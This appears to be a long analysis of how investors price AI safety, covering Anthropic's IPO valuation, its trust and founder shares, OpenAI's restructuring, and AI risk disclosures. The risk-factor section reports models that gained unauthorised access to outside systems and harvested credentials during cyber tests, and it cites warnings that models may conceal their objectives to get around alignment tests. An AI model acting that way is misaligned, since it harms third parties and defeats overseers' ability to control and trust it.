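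Gross margin matters because it limits free cash flow. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for Anthropic is mostly computing power. Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing power for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend 56 cents in the second, so Rolfes estimates that its gross margin rose from 29% to 44%. If the gross margin is 40% to 50%, he expects 30% to 35% of revenue to become free cash flow eventually. Anthropic would then need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at least seven times its run-rate revenue in mid-2026.

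Rolfes values Anthropic at $180 billion to $290 billion if its gross margin is below 35%, $550 billion to $875 billion in his base case, and as much as $1.65 trillion if the margin is above 55%. He also assumes lower revenue in the worse cases, so margin explains only part of these differences. The top of the base-case range is about three times the top of the low-margin range. In proportional terms, about half of that increase comes from higher revenue and half from a higher margin.

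In this model, safety work can easily look like a pure expense. Suppose Anthropic runs extra checks on its models' answers that cost one cent per dollar of revenue. If revenue reaches $400 billion in 2030, the checks will cost $4 billion that year and reduce the company's value today by about $29 billion. If they also make a ruinous accident less likely, the valuation won't include that benefit unless an analyst raises the revenue forecast or lowers the 12% return.

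An analyst could add the yearly chance of a company-ending failure to the calculation. A 1% chance each year would cut the $965 billion by about 13%, or $130 billion, and safety work that halved the chance would recover roughly half of that. Rolfes's 12% may already include some allowance for disaster, but he doesn't separate it out. He lists a market correction, a geopolitical shock and a bad stock-market debut by SpaceX as unpriced dangers, but doesn't mention an AI accident.

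Later commentary on the public offering gave safety more attention. Sharma asked whether Anthropic would still pause a release after missing a revenue target. Rolfes's model cannot account for this question because it holds the company's future behaviour fixed. An analyst who took the question seriously would need at least two forecasts, one in which Anthropic pauses and loses some revenue and another in which it continues and runs a greater risk.

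### Revenue multiples beside safety grades

PitchBook's June 2026 multiples can be set beside the grades that outside experts gave the same companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

| Company | Valuation | Estimated run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple | PitchBook quality score | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 | 8.2 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25 billion to $33 billion | 26 to 34 | 4.8 | C (2.28) |
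| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78.1 | 5.0 | F (0.65) |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | None | Cannot be calculated | 2.3 | Not graded |

Among the three graded companies, those with worse safety grades have higher multiples. This doesn't establish that investors punish safety, because three multiples would fall in exactly the opposite order to the grades one time in six by chance. Total valuations, by contrast, are higher for the companies with better grades.

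Different growth rates could produce either pattern, since investors accept a higher multiple when they expect faster growth. Fortune (2024) calculated that OpenAI's $157 billion valuation was 13 times its projected revenue for the following year. The valuation was about 44 times the company's reported monthly revenue, annualized. xAI's multiple of 78.1 may likewise reflect hopes for growth unrelated to its F grade.

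The xAI figure was also set differently. The merger assigned xAI $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion value, and Musk controlled both sides of the deal. Outside investors did not negotiate that price for xAI alone. If the merger had assigned xAI half as much, its multiple would be 39 without any change to its business or its safety work.

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is uncertain as well. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic's multiple could be 28 to 39 if its revenue excludes sales to Amazon and Google and the share it pays to cloud partners. That range overlaps with OpenAI's 26 to 34, though OpenAI's revenue might need adjusting too. A change in accounting could therefore change which company has the higher multiple.

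The grades may also be biased. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index. The seven experts set the grades, so this connection doesn't prove favouritism, but investors should know about it before relying on Anthropic's first place.

### Safe Superintelligence and its founder

Safe Superintelligence comes closest to having raised money on a safety promise alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing else first, so that commercial pressure would not interfere with safety. The company raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it reportedly raised another $2 billion at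 a valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by Greenoaks.

Investors did not base the $32 billion valuation on revenue. They also accepted a plan under which the company might earn nothing for years, which was a sacrifice if they could have invested in a business with customers instead. The plan did not deter them, and it may have attracted some of them.

But investors may have been paying mainly for Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in AI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Her company had no product either, and its main promise was AI that people could understand and adapt to their own needs. Investors were evidently willing to put billions into a famous founder's company even when its plan wasn't built around safety. The two companies also differ in their founders, research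 and prospects, so the $20 billion gap between their valuations can't be read as a safety premium.

The rise in valuation from $5 billion to $32 billion is even harder to explain by the promise, because the promise did not change during those seven months. Investors may have seen encouraging research in private, or general enthusiasm for AI may have grown.

An investor could also value Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion by treating it as a long shot. If she requires a 12% annual return, $1 trillion in five years is worth $567 billion today. Assuming the company would otherwise be worth nothing, she would need to believe it had about a 6% chance of reaching $1 trillion in that time. Its safety promise could raise that chance by attracting researchers, or lower it by delaying products.

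The price would be easier to interpret if Sutskever left and the promise remained. Gross, the company's first chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025, but a year later PitchBook was still using the $32 billion figure from before his departure.

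## Who controls the company and what investors pay for it

Investors in Safe Superintelligence have to trust Sutskever to keep his promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given people other than their managers some power to enforce their safety promises. The value of that power depends on who can remove directors, block a release or change the rules, and on who can take those powers away.

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that fails its safety tests, and a committee can enforce the promise. If the chief executive can replace the committee, investors still have only the chief executive's word. But the company might keep its promise even when a delay would cost $30 billion if nobody inside it can replace the committee. A careless company would not want such a committee, so creating one is evidence that the company takes safety seriously. The committee could also cost shareholders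 money, however, so investors might pay less for the shares.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. Investors could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors, and OpenAI advised them to think of an investment almost as a donation.

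A cap on returns can be expensive for investors even if it rarely applies. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and sees a 5% chance of getting back 40 times as much, a 20% chance of three times as much, and a 75% chance of nothing. Her expected payout is $2.6 billion. A cap of 10 times her money reduces that to $1.1 billion, even though it has only a 5% chance of applying. Venture investors depend on such rare outcomes to cover their losses on failed investments.

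OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote, but they could apply pressure in other ways. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Reuters reported that some investors were considering legal action. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, so staff could lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed.

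Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the firing. Although the board was not trying to stop a dangerous release, the episode suggests that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little force if the staff can leave together and a rich partner will hire them.

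Thrive's purchase went ahead in early 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion, close to the figure discussed before the crisis. Investors had learned that the board could suddenly fire the chief executive, which should have worried them, but also that it could not prevent the decision from being reversed.

### Two rounds that depended on restructuring

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. According to Reuters, the money would turn into shares only if OpenAI restructured and removed the cap on investors' returns. If that did not happen within two years, investors could ask for their money back or negotiate a lower valuation.

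The $40 billion round of March 2025 had a similar condition, under which the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The condition applied to the amount invested rather than the valuation, so it doesn't show that investors thought the old structure halved the company's value.

Neither deal shows what investors would have paid to end only the nonprofit's control, because OpenAI was then planning to end the cap as well. In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk made a more direct offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board refused. The offer may overstate what control was worth to an ordinary investor, because Musk was suing to stop the restructuring and a high bid would make it harder for OpenAI to compensate the nonprofit cheaply.

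In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all, but that the company would still remove the cap on investors' profits. That December, SoftBank completed its investment in the $40 billion round. Investors thus accepted nonprofit control once their profits were no longer capped.

This is probably the best evidence available on how investors price the two restrictions. They cared a great deal about the cap and much less about who appointed the directors. But SoftBank had already put billions into OpenAI, and withholding the rest would have hurt its own stake, so a new investor might have been stricter.

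### What the recapitalisation changed

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its commercial business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which received 26% of the shares. Employees had just sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, so the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. The foundation had given up its claim to everything above the cap, and the stake is the closest thing to a price for that claim. It is not a market price, because it came from negotiations that the attorneys general were watching closely.

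Under a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the separation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Unless the safety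 committee steps in, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion in the five months after the recapitalisation. The new safety conditions did not stop investors from paying more, but OpenAI was growing fast, and the recapitalisation that introduced the conditions also removed the cap. No known condition of the 2026 round involved the safety committee. Public investors may soon set their own price, because OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to Rolfes.

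### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance profit with the public good. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for breaching this duty, so being harmed by an Anthropic model does not entitle someone to enforce it. The duty mainly protects directors who choose safety over profit and does little to make them do so.

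The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove four of the seven directors, is meant to put such people on the board. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains, based on the final prospectus, that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects the committee's members to be independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

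The trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they would probably depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

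*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth place was empty because its previous holder, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Changing jobs is not improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, as auditors do.

A vacancy on the board can matter even more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who held the investors' seat. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the rest of the board, even though the trust had the right to elect a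 majority.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. It gives the founders no claim on profits, and selling more stock to the public does not dilute its voting power. Anthropic calls its arrangement a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" on the cover of the S-1.

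*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Class F share's votes follow those of the ordinary Class A shares unless most of the founders agree on how to use it. Other shareholders would therefore decide if the founders had no majority. The share disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days.

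Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the founders together own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes.

The pledge reduces how much money the founders would personally lose by putting safety first. At the offering price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. A delay that cut the share price by 3% would reduce that holding by $600 million, but only $120 million of the loss would come from the part the founder intends to keep. Outside shareholders have made no such pledge, so the founders may accept delays that other owners would oppose. The founders might also take risks that those owners would not, if they became convinced that the world needed Anthropic to stay ahead.

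Mowshowitz concludes that the founders cannot remove the trust's directors by themselves and would need the employees' help to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Before the listing, as loops points out, the company's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Any such power had to come from the trust's agreement, which was not public. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

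Much the same coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when the chief executive and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. At Anthropic, the coalition would also have a legal route. If the trust's directors blocked a model that the founders thought was safe, and staff feared for the value of their shares, the trustees could lose. But the founders would need employees' support, which protects the trust from the founders acting alone. Many of Anthropic's staff joined out of concern for safety and might refuse to help.

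Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. An investor seeking all the seats that the trust does not control would have to win elections over several years, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

### Who could actually stop a release

| | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
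|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, the founders the other three |
| Who normally decides on a release | The chief executive or a delegate | Managers, under the board's supervision |
| Who can step in from outside management | The foundation's safety committee can halt the release | The trust can advise, or replace directors |
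| Who could weaken that check | The foundation's board, within its agreement with California | The founders and employees together |
| Cap on investors' profits | None | None |

On paper, OpenAI has a more direct way to stop a model release than Anthropic does. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's S-1, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule the managers. The model might already be on sale by then. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board.

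Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. The notice would help if Anthropic planned to hand a model to another company, but the requirement may not cover an ordinary product launch.

Investors without votes can also influence a model's release through their contracts. Google can make some of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner reports that $10 billion of that funding remained after Google bought shares alongside the public offering. If holding back a model made Anthropic miss a target, the company could lose the funding as well as the sales. Zinner adds that suppliers' contracts also tie some payments to delivery milestones, but says there is no evidence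 that a supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic. The trustees have no comparable funding to withhold if the company misses a safety target.

### How analysts priced Anthropic's control structure

In June 2026, before these details were public, Rolfes gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for governance. He expected the S-1 to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of his five dimensions. He wanted to know whether the founders would have special voting shares and whether the trust would keep its status, both of which the S-1 later confirmed.

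Governance counts for 20% of his total, so the worst case would reduce Anthropic's overall score from 8.2 to 7.7 and the best would raise it to 8.3. At his figure of $117.7 billion per point, that is a possible loss of about $59 billion or gain of about $12 billion. The price per point mostly reflects Anthropic's size, so the $59 billion is not his estimate of a discount.

He preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because it was simpler, and he worried about shareholders' rights and a 60-to-90-day delay in the SEC's review. He did not consider whether the trust would make Anthropic's models safer. A company that designed its governance to score well on this scorecard would keep it simple and give shareholders more say.

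Axios thought a discount for Anthropic's public benefit status more likely if the status returned to the news, as it had during the dispute with the Pentagon, but did not estimate its size. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' control before the listing. The new shares took effect, so the shareholders apparently did not think this control would be ruinous, though they may just have preferred a listing with founder control to a long argument with the founders.

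### What founder control has done to other companies' valuations

Dual-class companies, in which some shares carry far more votes than others, have a much longer record. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg cites, followed technology companies that had listed since 1980 for three years each. The dual-class ones beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while the single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points.

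The good results of founder-controlled companies don't show that investors lose nothing when founders keep control. Founders with the best companies can most easily insist on keeping it, so the structure may not have caused the results. High returns after a listing also don't show that investors paid full price at the start. Returns would have been high if investors had discounted the shares for founder control and later found that they had worried too much.

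*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. It found that companies were worth less, relative to their assets, when insiders held more of the votes, and worth more when insiders had a claim to more of the profits. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes and a claim to about a tenth of the profits, and the gap will widen as they give shares away.

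*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, helps reconcile this with Ritter's figures. It compares dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from 1980 to 2015. The dual-class companies started with higher valuations, but the advantage had usually disappeared six to nine years after listing. A founder who was the best person to run the company at first may no longer be the best ten years later, and shareholders cannot replace her. The Class F share has no fixed end date, so this evidence suggests that a discount would be more likely in the 2030s than in Anthropic's first month of trading.

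Founders in these studies mostly wanted to make money, even if they also wanted to stay in charge. Anthropic gives part of the control to trustees with no financial stake, and no large listed company with a similar structure has existed long enough to study.

Alphabet's two listed share classes, one with a vote and one without, show what an ordinary vote is worth. Their prices have usually stayed within a percent or two of each other in recent years. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes, so an outsider's vote rarely changes anything. Anthropic's public shareholders are in the same position and "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the S-1. Comparing the prices of Alphabet's two classes doesn't show whether founder control lowers both.

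### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

The record of listed public benefit corporations is short and hard to interpret. Allbirds, a shoe company, lost most of its value within two years of listing in 2021. Vital Farms, which sells eggs and listed in 2020, was trading well above its offering price by 2024. Both companies have the same legal form, so demand for shoes and eggs explains the difference much better than legal form does.

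Veeva Systems is a better test because it was already listed when it became a public benefit corporation in 2021. It was worth about $40 billion, and about 99% of the votes cast by its shareholders were in favour. Even a 3% discount would have cost them $1.2 billion, so their votes suggest they did not expect one. But Veeva sells software to drug companies, and its shareholders could reasonably think that serving customers well would seldom conflict with serving the public. They also kept the power to vote out directors who took the public purpose further than they liked.

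xAI went the other way. It gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024 without announcing it, and CNBC reported the change only in 2025. Investors kept funding the company at rising valuations. If the legal status had been important to them, someone would probably have made the change public sooner.

### A discount, or no attention at all

Mission control may lower a company's value because it limits profit, or investors may ignore it because they expect it never to constrain the company. OpenAI's profit cap clearly fits the first view. Investors could calculate what the cap might cost them, and they refused to commit all their money until it was gone. Nonprofit control fits the second view better, since investors later paid in full even though the foundation was still in charge.

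But investors can take a trust's powers into account and still pay almost full price. Suppose the survival formula, with a denominator of 10%, values a company at $1 trillion, and each release blocked by the trust's directors costs 2.9% of that value, the earlier estimate for a three-month delay. If investors expect one block every ten years, the expected loss is 0.29% a year, which raises the denominator to 10.29% and cuts the value by 2.8%, or about $28 billion. If they expect one every hundred years, the value falls by only $3 billion.

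Even the larger discount would be too small to detect, because the range of values in Rolfes's base case for Anthropic was more than ten times as wide. An analyst who saw Anthropic trading 3% below her estimate would have no reason to attribute the gap to the trust.

The same directors could also raise the company's value. If they halved the chance of a company-ending failure, the gain of about 5% in the earlier example would exceed the loss from one block every ten years. Diversified shareholders would have even more reason to welcome them. A trust that never blocks anything can't provide this benefit, unless its existence alone makes managers more careful. So an investor who expects the trust never to block anything should leave out both the gain and the loss.

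Investors paid $83 a share at Anthropic's offering, and the underwriters sold every extra share they had an option on, according to Anthropic. Demand was evidently strong despite the trust and the founders' votes, but their effect on the price can't be measured without an otherwise identical company to compare. The market's reaction to a blocked release would reveal more. If the trust's directors held back an important model and the share price fell by much more than the delay itself would cost, investors would probably be expecting more blocked releases than they had before.

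## What companies must tell investors, and penalties for false claims

Until the trust's directors block a release, Anthropic's shareholders must rely mostly on the company's own account of how careful it is. The law regulates part of that account. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks of buying them in its prospectus, and buyers can sue if the description is wrong.

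### What counts as material

A company has to disclose material risks, which are those likely to matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. The US Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would cost the company. For a $1 trillion company, a 1% chance of total ruin is an expected loss of $10 billion, while a lawsuit certain to cost $50 million would take only 0.005% of its value. An unlikely AI disaster can therefore be material even if a small harm that happens every week is not.

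If a chatbot harms someone who owns no shares, the investor materiality test requires the company to warn investors only if the harm might lead to fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Under the alternative, called double materiality, the company would also report harms that never cost it anything. The SEC relies on the investor materiality test and has declined to write special disclosure rules for AI (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*).

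### Why a long warning protects the company

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, someone who bought shares in a public offering can recover her loss if the prospectus contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it had to include. She doesn't need to prove that the company lied or was careless. It is harder to sue over a blog post or a safety report, because the buyer generally has to prove that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused her loss.

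Shareholders cannot sue a company for warning of a disaster that never comes, but they may have a claim if it leaves out a danger that later does damage. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a planned sale of 825 million shares, worth $68.5 billion at the final price of $83. If the price later fell by 10% because of a danger missing from the prospectus, the buyers could claim up to about $6.8 billion, far more than the cost of adding a page of warnings.

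Courts also read a company's optimistic statements alongside its warnings. If a company writes that it expects to develop AI safely but also explains in detail how it might fail, a judge is less likely to find the prediction misleading.

But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 because it had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. Yahoo's successor, Altaba, paid $35 million in 2018 for failing to disclose a large data breach. Careful lawyers therefore keep checking whether the risks a company describes as possible have already occurred.

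### What Anthropic warned about

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus had about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 50,400 in the listing documents of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 in Meta's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic's the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. An investor reading 250 words a minute would need more than four and a half hours to finish them.

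Besides its general warning about catastrophic and existential risks, Anthropic warns that highly autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan reports that Anthropic also says its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the research meant to detect it.

For anyone trying to value a safety claim, the most important passage is Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure how aligned its models are may decline. Anthropic says this could happen because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If misaligned models become more likely to pass alignment tests, investors should trust Anthropic's future test results a little less than its past ones.

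Some of the risk factors describe past incidents. During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. According to Mills, Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

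### Whether the warnings are worth much

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, apparently because it wants to sound like a normal company. A reader can easily miss a few sentences about human extinction in a 94-page section that also covers leases, lawsuits and competitors. Other dangers get even less space. Chakravorti found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and no mention of workers losing their skills because of it.

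The warnings also don't commit Anthropic to any action. The company admits that its models' capabilities may grow faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them, but disclosing this as a risk factor doesn't oblige it to slow down if that happens. It could release a model whose alignment it could no longer measure, then cite its earlier warning.

In Anthropic's defence, a risk factor is supposed to inform buyers, and a company can make its promises in its charter, contracts and safety policy. Mills considers the filing "unusually candid". A company interested only in marketing its safety would probably not tell customers and investors that its alignment tests may be getting less reliable. Anthropic also takes a legal risk by being so open. Chakravorti notes that the company warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

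This defence works better for the admissions than for the predictions. Nobody can sue Anthropic for overstating the danger of extinction, so the company risks little by including that warning, whether or not its leaders worry about extinction. The account of four models breaking into real systems is specific and embarrassing, and the organisations involved can check it, so investors can learn something from it about how the models behave. None of the risk factors shows what Anthropic would give up to make its models safer.

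### One warning, rewritten twice

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects a year of progress that would otherwise take two years, and if AI plausibly accounts for a large part of the speedup. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic and published its findings in the middle of the share offering.

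| Date in 2026 | Document | What it told the reader |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI was speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Original prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
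| November 5 | METR's two reports | Progress was about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by the progress it expected |

The November 2 change is a good example of "may" becoming "has". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the three versions and found that Anthropic kept the admission in the November 10 filing. Few investors may have noticed it at first. The first amendment also newly disclosed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

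METR could compare the public version of the August report with a private one, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

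At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes 23.6 months of progress in a year, and the threshold is 24. The public wording was therefore true, but it would also have been true at 1.3, so readers could not tell that Anthropic was 11 days short of its own limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in July were low. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, also leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold then.

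METR's central estimate is about 2, but it could be from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The August report would be a weak basis for a lawsuit. It was not part of the prospectus, and Anthropic gave a more alarming account before it sold any shares to the public. Investors might even have paid more if they had known the higher figure. A company that expects its models to help build their successors wants fast progress, so many shareholders would welcome a number that safety researchers would take as a warning.

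The episode is more useful as evidence about safety claims. Anthropic has a better reputation for openness than most of its rivals, yet its risk report used the less worrying of two accurate descriptions. A rater working from public documents could not have noticed. METR noticed because Anthropic gave it the private version, and Anthropic let it publish the criticism a few weeks before the listing. Giving METR that much access was a credible signal because it exposed Anthropic to public criticism.

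Outsiders still can't check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic had a valid concern that the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Investors therefore have to trust METR's finding, though METR has less reason than Anthropic to slant it.

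By November 6, Cotra had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. It did not name the models, estimate the acceleration or give a date, so an analyst would struggle to use the news in a forecast.

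Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company seems to have told share buyers before making any other public announcement. Legal liability may well be the reason. METR's findings were already public, so it would have been risky to sell shares while still stating in the prospectus that no current model had exceeded the threshold.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond with closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, more security research and risk reports open to outside review.

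### How often companies warn of the harm that happens

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether risk factors cover the harm that AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI involved. They used two language models to sort the incidents and the filings' warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human's labels. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the incident.

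In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as software that makes errors or lets attackers in, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one.

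One would expect this pattern if companies follow the law and warn only about costs to themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a missing warning doesn't prove a breach. They also can't tell whether the undisclosed harms cost the company nothing or cost it money and went unreported.

Companies disclosed half of the incidents, but a vague sentence about a type of risk was enough to count as disclosure. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) traced AI incidents into later filings and found that only 1.3% led a company to revise its warning in a way that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. Investors who wait for the next annual report will therefore usually learn nothing specific about an AI accident.

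Coverage is improving, as the share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. AI also became a standard entry in risk factors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Conference Board figures showing that 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% in 2025.

Investors may learn less from each warning as more companies include one. Suppose one company in ten faces a serious AI risk and all of those companies warn about it. If 12% of companies give the warning, most of them face the risk, but if 72% give it, only about one in seven does. Something similar happened with cybersecurity warnings, which were associated with later breaches until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include them regardless of their exposure.

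Records of actual events seem to work better than warnings. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. If AI companies similarly reported how many serious incidents they had each quarter, investors could compare them. However, the leading developers have mostly not made public financial filings. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it was private and so had no filings to compare.

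### AI washing and vague praise

Regulators have acted against several companies for AI washing, which means misleading investors about what a company's AI does or how much AI it uses. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about using AI. In January 2025, Presto Automation, a listed company, settled with the SEC without a fine over claims about its AI for taking drive-through orders, most of which needed human help. That April, US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were making by hand.

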